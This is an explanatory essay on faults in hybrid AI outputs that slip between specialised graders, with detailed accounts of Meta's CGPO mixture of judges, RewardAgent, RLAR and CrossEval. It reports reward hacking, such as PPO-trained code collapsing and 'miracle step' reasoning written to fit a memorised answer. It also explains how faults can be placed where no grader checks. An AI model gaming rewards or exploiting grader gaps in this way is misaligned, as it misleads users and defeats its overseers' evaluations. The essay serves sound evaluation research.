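# Outputs that fall between specialised AI graders

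## Specialised graders and answers that need more than one of them

Developers of AI systems cannot read every answer a model produces, so they rely on graders. A grader is a program, model or person that turns an output into a verdict or a score. Graders measure how good a model is, and during training they supply the reward that makes some behaviours more common and others less common. Most graders handle one kind of question well. A test suite can run code, a fact-checker can compare a claim with a source, and a model trained on people's choices can estimate which of two paragraphs readers will prefer.

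Many answers need more than one specialised grader. For example, a language model might draft these two sentences for a charity's newsletter: "Donations rose 25%, from £40,000 to £50,000. One in four of our neighbours has joined in." The arithmetic is right, since the extra £10,000 is a quarter of £40,000, and the prose is fluent. But the second sentence does not follow from the first, because the figures don't show how many people gave. One large cheque could account for the whole rise. A program that recomputes percentages passes the first sentence and a model that scores prose passes the second, so the newsletter goes out with the unsupported claim in it.

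The newsletter is a hybrid output, meaning a single answer whose quality depends on two or more domains of competence. A grader's domain of competence is the set of questions on which its verdicts are reliable enough for the purpose at hand. Few studies treat faults that fall between these domains as a distinct problem. Most of the evidence concerns one grader at a time, so claims about hybrid outputs are often inferences from it.

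### What each grader receives and leaves out

A unit test runs a piece of code on one chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Its verdict is very reliable for that input but gives no information about others. To find flaws that tests miss, *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) built formal specifications for 500 real software issues, so that a proof checker could settle whether a fix works on every permitted input. About a quarter of the fixes by the model Claude Opus 4.8 that passed every hidden test were flawed. *SWE-ABS* (2026) divides such misses into coverage gaps, where no test runs the changed code, and semantic blind spots, where the tests run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially right.

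Tests also check only how code behaves. For *Research Update* (2025), reviewers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, looked for missing documentation, thin test coverage, formatting problems and hard-to-maintain code, as well as broken functionality. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had a single attempt, without the feedback a human contributor gets.

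Answer matching compares a final answer with a stored correct one. A rule-based matcher compares the symbols, and a model-based matcher checks whether two expressions mean the same thing. A language model can also compare longer answers. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), it receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and returns a verdict. A comparison that covers only the final result doesn't check the working. For *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had people annotate model responses to 2,500 science and mathematics prompts. In 16.98% of the responses, the final answer was right but the derivation was flawed.

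Fact-checkers for long texts usually use the method from *FActScore* (2023), which splits a text into atomic facts (short sentences that each carry one piece of information) and checks each one against a knowledge source such as Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that the source supports, and it does not account for what the facts suggest together.

A reward model is trained to predict which outputs people prefer, or what effect an output has. Developers use it to select outputs or to train other models. It takes the prompt and the whole answer and returns a number. Because people prefer answers for many reasons at once, it is hard to tell from that number how well an answer does on any one of them. *RewardBench 2* (2025) therefore tests reward models by domain. One domain covers whether they detect hallucinations and other basic errors, and another covers whether they avoid arbitrary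 preferences among equally correct answers, such as different answers to a request to name a colour of the rainbow.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade another model's output. It can receive the whole newsletter, so in principle it can grade every part. But *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reviews findings that judges often replace the stated criteria with their own interpretations, and that they conflate separate qualities such as fluency and relevance.

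Rubrics are an attempt to grade each criterion separately. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, and a grader called the verifier decides, one criterion at a time, whether the output meets each. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares this with giving the judge the whole rubric at once, and keeps the one-at-a-time version as its main method because of the halo effect, long known from human raters, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for the rest. Rubrics also serve as training targets, notably in medicine and science. A rubric covers only the criteria on its list, so if none of them covers whether the neighbours sentence follows from the donations figure, no verifier will check that.

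Human specialists can follow an argument from one part of an answer to another within their own field, but their judgments are noisy. METR gave its maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, without revealing who wrote them, and the maintainers accepted only 68%. LLM judges are not a close substitute for specialists. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose between pairs of answers to 25 instructions per field. The LLM judges agreed with the specialists' overall preference 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health, compared with 50% expected by chance.

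### Competence as something to measure

Calling a model a "finance judge" does not make it competent in finance. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels*. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions in 80 two-part conversations, with full reference answers, which took about an hour per question. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark, after finding that 15 of its 40 reference answers were wrong or had invalid reasoning. Six language models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Three annotators graded each response and were told to mark it wrong if any part was wrong. They were unanimous on 54% of the responses, and the researchers dropped the 14% without a clear consensus.

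Five of the six models then acted as judges. In pairwise grading, the judge had to pick the correct response out of two, with either no reference answer, one it had written itself, or the experts' reference. Every judge had also answered the questions as a candidate, so the researchers could separate the questions it had got right from those it had got wrong.

They measured agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance. With two equally common outcomes and no ties, a κ of 0.78 corresponds to agreement in 89% of cases and a κ of 0.30 to agreement in 65%.

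| Judge | No reference, judge had answered correctly | No reference, judge had answered wrongly | Expert reference, judge had answered correctly | Expert reference, judge had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

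Without a reference, all five judges were much weaker on questions they could not answer themselves, and Phi-4 was no better than chance. A reference written by the judge itself did not help on those questions. With its own reference, GPT-4o's agreement rose to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and fell to 0.16 on the others. Grading one response at a time was harder, and GPT-4o without a reference reached 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others.

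The questions a model fails are probably harder to grade, which explains some of the gap. It cannot explain most of it, because GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators returned to 0.83 on the same questions when it had an expert reference. A more serious problem is that the annotators were also given that reference and told to grade by it, so some of the agreement comes from using the same document. The judges are also old models. Newer ones can answer more finance questions and, if the pattern holds, can judge more of them too, so the limits of their competence will need to be measured again.

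Later work supports this. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) gave judges several candidate answers per question and found that the judges ranked them far more reliably when correct answers were common in the full pool. When correct answers were scarce, plausible but wrong rationales could dominate the comparisons. The difference remained even when the mix of right and wrong answers shown to the judge stayed constant.

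So a domain of competence belongs to a grader together with its inputs and its question. GPT-4o with a correct reference has a wider domain than GPT-4o without one. And the same model can be reliable on one question about a response and less so on the next. In tests by Wang and colleagues, CompassVerifier-32B, a model built to compare final answers, was right about the final answer 88.68% of the time, but right about the answer and derivation together only 73.29% of the time. (The test set consists of cases that another verifier had found hard, so both figures are lower than they would be on ordinary work.)

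Agreement with human labels does not establish a judge's competence either. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that predictors using only the surface form of answers reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. They instead require a judge to keep its verdict when an edit leaves the quality in question intact, and to change it when a small edit alters that quality. Replacing "rose" with "climbed" should not affect a verdict on the charity's arithmetic, while replacing £50,000 with £45,000 should reverse it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise measures accuracy, resistance to bias and two other properties without combining them into one score.

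### Why better specialised graders do not close the gap

Write the answer as two parts, y₁ and y₂. Let C₁(y₁) be true when the first part is sound and C₂(y₂) when the second is, and let F(y₁, y₂) be true when the parts fit together. The whole answer is good only if all three hold. Now suppose two perfect graders, so that g₁(y₁) always equals C₁(y₁) and g₂(y₂) always equals C₂(y₂), and accept every answer that passes both. The share of faulty answers among those accepted is

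P(F is false | C₁ and C₂ are true).

Neither g₁ nor g₂ appears in this expression. If 8% of answers with sound parts have parts that do not fit together, then 8% of the accepted answers are faulty, and grading arithmetic or prose more accurately will not lower that figure. The catch rate (the share of faulty outputs that a grading arrangement flags) is zero for these faults.

Combining the two scores more cleverly does not help. If the charity's first sentence stays and the second becomes "A fifth of this year's total is growth on last year", the new sentence does follow, since £10,000 is a fifth of £50,000. Both versions of the newsletter pass for arithmetic and for prose, so any rule that uses only those two verdicts, whether an average, a minimum or a weighted vote, must treat them alike. Telling them apart takes a third grader g₃(y₁, y₂) that receives both parts and is competent on F.

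The argument assumes that each verdict depends on one part alone, so in principle it does not apply to an LLM judge or a human editor who receives the whole newsletter. How often they catch the fault has to be measured.

### Uncovered parts, unchecked links and swayed verdicts

An uncovered part of a hybrid output is one that no competent grader examines. Suppose the newsletter adds that donors can deduct their gifts from tax. If the only graders are an arithmetic checker and a prose model, neither tests that claim. A part can also go unchecked even when a grader is assigned to it. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes a training reward called KnowRL, whose factuality term looks up Wikipedia pages by title. Free-form questions have no title to look up, so the term provides no signal on those prompts.

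When part of an answer has no suitable grader, the cause is often routing, the step that decides which graders receive an output. A router that gives each prompt a single category, as in Meta's mixture of judges, can leave the parts of a mixed answer outside that category without a suitable grader. The first grader can fix this by deferring, which means passing the case to a stronger grader or a person instead of deciding it, but only if it detects that the case is beyond its ability.

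An unchecked link is a relation between parts of an answer that no grader examines, even though each part is graded, as in the neighbours sentence. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) reports a real case, a biography of "Dick Hanley" written by the model Llama-2-13b-chat. The biography combines the 1936 birth of a swimmer of that name with the 1970 death of another Dick Hanley, who was in American football. It describes a man who never existed, but it scores 100% on *FActScore* because Wikipedia supports each atomic fact. The metric is based on the assumption that a paragraph is true if all its claims are true.

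Chiang and Lee's fix groups the facts that a reader would take to be about one person and requires a single Wikipedia entity to support the whole group. Under human annotation, this lowered the scores of two open models by 8% to 16%. Every name in their test belongs to several people, so the drop would presumably be smaller for ordinary biographies.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested evaluators on summaries in which every event is true but the order suggests false causes. To make them, they broke 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events and had a model retell the events in a different order. They scored evaluators by AUC, roughly the probability that a faithful summary gets a higher score than a reordered one, with 50% as chance. FActScore, running on GPT-4o mini, reached 50.45%. The same model reached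 64.23% when given the whole text, the best result among the existing evaluators they tried.

Checking facts one by one discards their order before any verdict is reached, and a stronger model could not recover it. Judging the whole text keeps the order, so newer models may well do better than 64%, but a judge won't necessarily use that information.

A swayed verdict is a verdict on one part that shifts because of irrelevant material in another part. If the newsletter gave the rise as 35%, a judge might reject that sentence alone but pass it inside a warm, well-written paragraph. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Can You Trick the Grader?* that irrelevant wording shifted LLM judges' scores for mathematical correctness. The effect can occur without anyone intending it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, treats halo as an ordinary property of raters that distorts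 the feedback students get on their strengths and weaknesses.

Showing a grader only the part it has to grade prevents the other parts from swaying its verdict, but it can also leave the links between parts unchecked. Another grader therefore needs to receive the parts together.

### Accident, selection and intent

The same hidden fault can have different origins, and it may not be possible to tell which from the text alone. Some faults are accidents, as in the Hanley biography, where the model had received search results about several people with the same name and mixed them up. There is no reason to think that the mix-up served any purpose or that a grader had ever rewarded it.

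Selection by training works differently. Suppose a preference model scores the neighbours sentence a little higher than the drier sentence about a fifth of the total, and the arithmetic checker passes both. Training on the sum of the two scores then makes sentences like the neighbours one more common. This can happen without the model aiming to mislead, because the reward favours liveliness and doesn't penalise the broken link.

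Mathematics, where answer matching is the usual reward, provides evidence for this mechanism. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a small model trained on final answers alone. They sorted its correct answers with unsound reasoning into six patterns, including the "miracle step", a jump to the right result with no valid derivation before it. When they made the model answer without working, the right answer appeared among its top 64 candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, against 63% for the other patterns. This suggests the model often had the answer already, probably in part from memory, and wrote reasoning to fit it. A final-answer reward gives such reasoning the same score as a proof. Rewarding the reasoning against problem-specific rubrics cut miracle steps by 71%, the strongest sign that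 the choice of grader affects how often they occur.

Rewards meant to cover the neglected quality can also miss it. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* compared several methods for training models to be factual and found that their rewards favoured length, format or brevity rather than the factuality that the benchmarks measure.

The remaining origin is intent, where a person or a model deliberately arranges an answer to mislead as a whole even though each part passes. A fundraiser who knows that the office checks only percentages could write the neighbours sentence on purpose. The reordered summaries of Zheng and colleagues are an experimental example.

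How well the frequency of such faults can be estimated depends on their origin. If they are accidental, a random sample of outputs gives a fair estimate. If training selects for them, it can make them more common, so an estimate made before training may be too low afterwards. Someone who introduces faults deliberately can study the graders and put the faults where none of them checks, so a rate measured with one set of graders may not hold for another.

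## Meta's mixture of judges, which gives each prompt one category

Meta's *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, September 2024) introduced Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), a method for training one language model on several kinds of task at once. CGPO gives every prompt exactly one category, which determines which graders examine the answers. Meta calls these graders a "mixture of judges", although some of them are ordinary programs. The paper describes the design in enough detail to work out which graders would examine the answers to a request that spans several categories.

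### How one training step works

The developers first divide the training prompts into non-overlapping categories. They can do this while collecting the data, or have a language model sort the prompts using a definition of each category. Meta's experiment had five categories: general chat, instruction following, maths and code, engagement (answers that users are likely to mark as liked) and harmful intent. Each category has its own judges, reward model and optimiser settings, though two categories may share a reward model.

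At each step, the model being trained writes one or more answers to a batch of prompts from each category. Every judge assigned to the category returns a pass or a fail on every answer, and a single fail makes the answer a violation. The reward model also scores each answer. Its raw scores are hard to compare between prompts, so CGPO measures each answer a against a baseline answer ā to the same prompt s:

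R(s, a) = σ(r(s, a) − r(s, ā))

Here r is the raw score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The result estimates the probability that the new answer is better than the baseline. In CRPG, one of three optimisers Meta tried, an answer that passes every judge keeps this reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. An answer with a violation gets 0, however high the reward model scores it.

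In one of the paper's examples, the problem is to simplify 9 × 12/7 × (−35/36), which equals −15. The reward model gave 4.75 to a response ending in 15 and 4.59 to a response with the right answer. If the right response were the baseline, the wrong one would get a reward of σ(0.16), or about 0.54, while a response that scored the same as the baseline would get 0.5. Training would therefore slightly favour the wrong sign. The maths judge lowers the wrong response's reward from 0.54 to 0.

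The last stage combines the categories. Training computes a gradient gₗ for each category l, meaning the direction in which to adjust the model's weights w, and adds the gradients together:

w_new = w_old + α(ρ₁g₁ + ρ₂g₂ + … + ρ_L g_L)

The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment, and the developers choose the category weights ρ in advance. This sum combines what the model learned from different prompts, not several judges' views of one answer. Only the judges for an answer's own category score it.

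### What the five judges compare

| Judge | What it is | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| False refusal | A fine-tuned Llama 3.0 8B classifier | The response alone, with patterns typical of refusals |
| Precise instructions | A program | The form of the response, with over 30 types of explicit request, such as a set number of paragraphs |
| Maths and code | Programs | A final answer with a stored answer, or the behaviour of code with unit tests |
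| Factuality | Llama 3.0 70B Instruct | The response, with a stored true answer to the question |
| Safety | LlamaGuard2, a safety classifier | The response, with a list of unsafe kinds of content |

The training set-up also lists a style check for two of the categories.

Several of these judges are narrower than their names suggest. The refusal judge never receives the prompt, so it can detect a refusal but not whether the refusal was justified. In general chat, it relies on the sorting step to have kept harmful requests out. The factuality judge runs only on prompts from TriviaQA (trivia) and ARC (school science), two sets of questions with known answers. For a question about who was US President when the first *Peanuts* cartoon appeared, the judge is instructed to decide whether the response contains the stored answer, Harry S. Truman. A response that named Truman but gave the wrong year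 for the cartoon could pass.

The unit tests are stronger, and one of the paper's own examples accidentally shows why they are needed. The paper compares two pieces of code that check whether a number is a perfect cube. The reward model gave 1.8 to a hard-coded list of supposed cubes, which the paper labels low quality, and 0.96 to a short formula, which it labels high quality. The explanation above the formula proposes a sound method, checking whether the cube root is a whole number. But the code calls Python's integer *square* root function, so it rejects 27, because the function returns 5 and 5 cubed is 125. A single test with the input 27 would reveal the error, but a person reading the answer could easily miss it, as the "high quality" label suggests.

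### A persuasive letter filed under general chat

Suppose a resident asks for a letter persuading the town council to keep the library open on Saturdays, and says that the library gets 12,000 Saturday visits a year and that Saturday opening costs £18,000. The model writes, "Saturday opening costs just £1.20 a visit. If you end it, the town will lose 12,000 library visits a year." The £1.20 is an arithmetic error, since £18,000 divided by 12,000 is £1.50. The second sentence doesn't follow from the figures, because some Saturday visitors would come on another day.

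Meta describes general chat as prompts without unsafe intent that mainly involve gathering information or casual conversation. This is the closest of the five categories for the letter, though not a perfect fit. The refusal judge passes the letter because it isn't a refusal. The factuality judge doesn't run, because the prompt comes from neither question set and has no stored answer. The maths judge doesn't run either, because it belongs to another category.

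The only remaining check is the helpfulness reward model, which could in principle score the letter lower for the wrong division. But Xu and colleagues added the maths judge because reward models often fail to assess mathematical correctness. If the people whose choices trained the reward model liked forceful letters, the £1.20 version could score higher than the £1.50 version, and no judge would reduce its reward to 0.

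Moving the letter to the maths category would not fix this. In that category, the model is prompted to end with a sentence stating its final answer, which the judge compares with a stored one. The letter has no final answer, and nobody has stored one for it. A developer could store £1.50 and require the letter to end with the cost per visit. The judge would then catch the bad division (the uncovered part), but it would still not check the claim about lost visits (the unchecked link).

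The letter is invented, but one of Meta's training prompts has a similar structure. It asks for the main architectural styles of European churches, in English and using only capital letters. The only information stored for the judge is the capital-letters requirement, so an answer in capitals that names the wrong styles passes, and only the reward model can lower its score. This is direct evidence that some training prompts had two requirements but a judge for only one, though it doesn't show how often the model answered them wrongly.

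### Why Meta separated the categories

Giving each prompt one category avoids a problem with a common alternative, which is to train several reward models and apply the same weighted sum of their scores to every prompt. Xu and colleagues point out that a mix of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may work well for safe questions but produce risky answers to dangerous ones. With separate categories, a request for bomb-making instructions gets a safety reward model and a safety judge, and neither affects how answers to a question about Abraham Lincoln's birthday are scored.

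Separate categories also let developers choose judges with each reward model's weaknesses in mind, and vary the training settings. For maths, code and instruction following, where the judges are precise and finding a right answer may take many attempts, Meta generated more answers per prompt and let the model move further from its starting point. For general chat, which lacks precise judges, it generated fewer answers and kept the model closer. Keeping it closer would give the library letter some protection, because the model couldn't drift as far towards whatever the reward model scores too highly.

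Giving each prompt one category assumes that the prompt has one main purpose, so checks from other categories would be irrelevant or harmful. But the resident needs the letter to be persuasive and its division to be correct, and these goals do not conflict. Sorting the prompt removes a relevant kind of check along with the irrelevant ones.

Meta used a single helpfulness reward model for general chat, instruction following, and maths and code. Xu and colleagues say these tasks were positively correlated, so they expected one model trained on blended data to do better than three separate ones. They do not present this as a measured result.

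Later evidence supports the same conclusion. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained several base models with one recipe, varying only the prompts and the reward. Training on chat prompts scored by a reward model worked nearly as well as training on maths prompts with checkable answers, even on tests of maths and code. Mixing the two sets of prompts under one reward model kept the gains in maths and added most of the gains on open-ended tasks. This weakens the case for separate reward models in these domains. It is less relevant to safety, where goals conflict more sharply, and to cases like the letter, where a single prompt makes two demands, because the paper mixed different prompts.

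### What the judges prevented

Xu and colleagues compared CGPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Both runs started from the same partly trained version of Llama 3.0 70B and lasted 600 steps. The PPO run had no judges and used one reward model, trained on all the preference data, for every prompt. The results differed most on two coding benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval. "Four examples" means the test prompt included four solved problems.

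| Coding test | Starting model | After PPO | After CGPO (CRPG optimiser) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, no examples | 51% | 0.2% | 63% |
| MBPP, four examples | 57% | 62% | 62% |
| HumanEval, no examples | 15% | 0.6% | 76% |
| HumanEval, four examples | 70% | 66% | 71% |

Xu and colleagues describe the collapse as reward hacking, meaning that the model learned to earn a high reward without doing the task well. When given four examples to follow, the PPO model still solved about as many MBPP problems as the CGPO model, so it had not forgotten how to program. More likely, it had learned to write answers in a form that scored well with the reward model but failed the tests, and the examples led it to return to a usable form.

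In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues removed all the judges from CGPO and kept everything else, including the separate categories and their reward models. Coding scores without examples fell sharply after about 180 steps, much as they had under PPO, and the gains in maths were smaller. The judges were therefore needed to prevent the collapse, even with separate categories. The paper does not test the judges without the categories, so the case for giving each prompt one category rests on the argument about conflicting goals and on the performance of CGPO as a whole.

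That package did well elsewhere. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark in which GPT-4 compares each answer with one of its own, the best CGPO variant won 43.2% of comparisons and PPO won 24.8%. On the MATH benchmark, the best variant scored 48% and PPO scored 46%. The conflict over safety remained, however. The variant with the fewest false refusals (4%) also had the most unsafe answers (5%), and the variant with the fewest unsafe answers (1%) refused 24% of harmless requests. PPO was in between, with 12% false refusals and 3% unsafe answers.

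No test was designed to measure hybrid outputs. The maths and coding benchmarks check final answers and program behaviour. IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, has 541 prompts that may each contain several requests, but it scores only the requests that a program can verify. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, probably include some mixed requests, and their LLM judge receives the whole answer. But its overall preference doesn't show whether the figures in an answer were right or whether the conclusions followed from them. The results are good evidence that judges help within a category, but they don't cover hybrid outputs like the library letter.

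### Choosing several graders for one prompt

The router in RewardAgent, a system from *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025), can select more than one checker for a prompt. It is a language model that receives the instruction and a description of each available checker. One of the system's two checkers assesses factuality by looking for evidence about claims, and the other writes and runs short Python programs that test explicit constraints such as length or format. For the question about churches, the router could select both, which would cover the part that Meta's arrangement left to the reward model.

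RewardAgent then adds the selected checkers' scores to the score from a preference model, with equal weights. Under CGPO, a failed check reduces the reward to 0, but in RewardAgent a high preference score can make up for a failed check.

Each checker mainly affected accuracy on the ability it was built to check. Removing the factuality checker reduced accuracy on RM-Bench, a test that includes pairs of answers differing in factual correctness, from 73.1% to 54.0%, but accuracy on the test of explicit constraints fell only from 75.5% to 73.6%. Removing the constraint checker reduced accuracy on the constraints test to 60.4%, while RM-Bench accuracy rose slightly to 74.7%. Because the two abilities had separate benchmarks, these figures don't show how reliably the router selects both checkers when a prompt needs both.

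The factuality checker also saves money by verifying only the claims on which the two answers it receives differ. If one library letter gives £1.20 a visit and the other £1.50, the checker might verify those figures. But if both letters wrongly say that the town will lose 12,000 visits, it won't check that claim and will miss the mistake.

### Building a grader for each query

*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) goes further, with a system that can create new graders. The system starts with a library containing one general reward model. For each query, a language model decides whether the library already has a suitable tool. If it doesn't, one agent can search the model-sharing site Hugging Face for a specialised reward model and wrap it in code, and another can write a checking program from scratch. The system tests each new tool before adding it to the library.

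Matching the tool to the domain clearly helped. When Feng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with a single general reward model, its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 60.5% to 11.3%. With RLAR, it rose to 73.6%. RLAR also raised the model's average score across maths, code, translation and conversation from 37.8 to 41.7, and Qwen3-8B's from 29.1 to 47.2.

But selecting one tool for each query is still single-category routing. RLAR labels each query with its *main* type of task, in no more than three words, and then picks one tool. The library letter would probably get a label such as "persuasive writing". RLAR's agents wrote 118 checking programs, including "Numeric Accuracy" and "No Unsupported Claims", which sound useful for this letter. With one tool per query, though, running either of them would mean not running a model that scores the prose.

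RLAR relied on general graders much of the time. Reward models based on language models received 96.4% of the calls during training, and one general-purpose model received 52.5%. For 43.8% of essay-writing tasks, RLAR's search found no specialised reward model, so it used its default. It would plausibly do the same for a letter.

Better selection would make little difference here. In a separate test on 400 items from RewardBench 2, the selector chose among 50 reward models and reached 90.4% accuracy, against 87.2% for the best single model. A perfect selector would have reached only 93.5%, because no model in the pool got the remaining items right. Each of the 400 items comes from a single domain, as in RLAR's training benchmarks, so this test doesn't cover hybrid outputs either.

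### Routing by domain in 2026

In 2026, developers still reported choosing graders by domain, and some also trained a separate model for each domain. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained specialist models, each with prompts and rewards from its own domain. It then replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its previous model with on-policy distillation, in which a single model writes answers and learns to match what the specialists would have written. *InfiX-V1* (2026), from November, likewise trains specialists separately and uses them as fixed teachers for a combined model. It grades maths by checking whether two expressions are equivalent, instruction following by constraint checks, and code by unit tests. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) chooses among exact matching, code execution and domain-specific reward models based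 on the type of task.

The combined model has to answer mixed requests, even if each of its teachers was trained with rewards from a single domain. Whether that matters depends on how the developers grade open-ended work. DeepSeek grades easily verified tasks with rules or tests, and has the model itself grade the rest against rubrics. This could catch both faults in the library letter if someone wrote a rubric that checked the cost per visit and whether the claim about lost visits follows.

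Other systems apply several graders to the same output. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a "hybrid verifier" that runs tests and then uses a learned judge to assess style, explanation or safety. For some tasks, *InfiX-V1* multiplies the test reward by scores between 0 and 1 for the solution and the agent's behaviour, so a zero on any of them cancels the reward, much like a violation in CGPO. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions, is far more lenient. It weights an LLM judge's rubric score and a pass-or-fail rule nine to one, so a prediction with full marks from the judge keeps 90% of the maximum reward even when it fails the rule.

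## How often tasks combine abilities, and how well combined answers are graded

The library letter shows how a fault can get past a set of graders, but not how often. This depends on how many answers are hybrid, how many of those contain a fault, and how many of the faults the graders miss. Studies of chat logs give some idea of how many requests are mixed. The most detailed evidence on faults and grading comes from CrossEval, a benchmark in which half the tasks combine two abilities.

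### What CrossEval combines

In *Law of the Weakest Link*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) defined seven abilities that developers usually test separately: English, reasoning, coding, image recognition, tool use (such as browsing the web or running code), long context (working from very long documents) and Spanish. The researchers, most at Meta and some at the University of Illinois, then chose seven pairs to test together. In one task that pairs tool use with reasoning, the model has to find Tokyo's rainfall figures for the past ten years and work out which way the total has been trending.

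The researchers chose the pairs partly to cover the separate abilities and partly by counting which combinations were common in public logs of user queries. Neither the paper nor its appendices give the counts, so the choice is weak evidence that these combinations are common and doesn't show what share of requests they make up.

None of CrossEval's pairs includes English, perhaps because most of the prompts are in English. But CrossEval also counts business writing, social media posts and other prose as English, so it doesn't test the combination of English and reasoning that a request like the library letter would involve.

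CrossEval's combined tasks overlap with hybrid outputs but are not the same, partly because an ability that a model needs is different from a domain in which a grader is competent. To add up the figures in a chart, a model needs image recognition and reasoning, but a single program that stores the correct total can grade the answer. The charity newsletter, by contrast, is easy for a model to write but needs several graders.

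Annotators wrote 100 prompts for each ability and each pair of abilities, aiming for 10% easy, 30% medium and 60% hard. The researchers collected three responses to each prompt, mostly from Llama and GPT models. Two experts then scored each response from 1 to 5 and explained their scores. This produced 1,400 prompts, 4,200 responses and 8,400 expert ratings.

### Scores on combined tasks

Zhong and colleagues used this material to grade new responses from 17 models, all released by the end of 2024. GPT-4o judged the responses, and the researchers converted its scores to a scale from 1 to 100. The models averaged 65.72 on single abilities and 58.67 on pairs.

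In 58 cases, a model's scores on the two separate abilities differed by more than 3 points. In 38 of these, the model's score on the combined task was lower than both separate scores. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, scored 56.81 on reasoning, 51.00 on image recognition and 49.88 on tasks that needed both. In the other 20, the combined score fell between the two but closer to the lower one. Zhong and colleagues call this pattern the law of the weakest link.

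The pattern was less uniform when Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the same models. Of the 48 cases that met the 3-point condition, the combined score was below both separate scores in 24, between the two but closer to the lower in 18, and closer to the higher in 6.

A model can score lower on a combined task than on either ability alone without having special trouble joining the two. If it gets one kind of step right 80% of the time and another kind 70% of the time, and its errors on the two are unrelated, it will get both right 56% of the time. CrossEval's scores are average ratings, not success rates, so this calculation doesn't apply exactly, but a task with two chances to fail should still get lower ratings.

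The prompts also differ between most categories, so some of the gap could come from harder prompts. Comparing English and Spanish reasoning avoids this problem, because the Spanish prompts are translations of the English ones. Twelve of the 17 models did worse in Spanish, but the average drop across all 17 was only 1.6 points.

A small experiment gives better evidence that the weaker ability matters most. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-4o write instructions to improve one ability at a time and gave them to two models. With instructions about image recognition, Claude 3 Haiku gained 3.71 points on images and lost 1.36 on reasoning, and its combined score rose by 4.58. With instructions about reasoning, it gained 2.85 points on reasoning and lost 0.99 on images, and its combined score fell by 3.46. Each score rests on only 100 prompts, so changes of this size could partly be noise.

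All of this concerns models from 2024, and the closest later work addresses different questions. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) tested newer models on 820 problems, each requiring several kinds of reasoning. In one, a historian has a letter dated October 1955 and asks which building hosted the meeting it describes. The letterhead includes a ZIP code, but the United States had no ZIP codes until 1963, so the meeting probably never took place.

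The models span about three units on GIM's ability scale, but a model's score on one category of problem was usually within a few tenths of a unit of its overall score. Patel and colleagues attribute this evenness to the typical problem drawing on several abilities, whatever its category. GIM has no matching set of single-ability tasks, so it doesn't show whether newer models still do worse when they have to combine abilities.

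Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single general dimension dominates AI models' scores across 39 benchmarks, so models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on most of the others. But a model can improve at everything and still have one ability that lags behind.

The low scores are also limited as evidence about grading, because GPT-4o gave them and they reflect faults it detected. Finding the faults a judge misses requires comparing its scores with a better source.

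### How closely judges agreed with experts

CrossEval's expert ratings are such a source, although the experts often disagreed with each other. In a pilot on 30% of the material, their agreement rate was 33.65%. Zhong and colleagues revised the guidelines twice and had new raters review the earlier ratings, and agreement rose to 45.79% and then 47.38%. Part of the rise may have come from raters seeing what others had written. On the full set, agreement reached 54.93%.

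Exact agreement is hard to reach on a five-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, rose from 0.48 to 0.76. With 55% exact agreement, alpha can be that high only if it counts near misses as partial agreement, so most of the disagreements were probably small.

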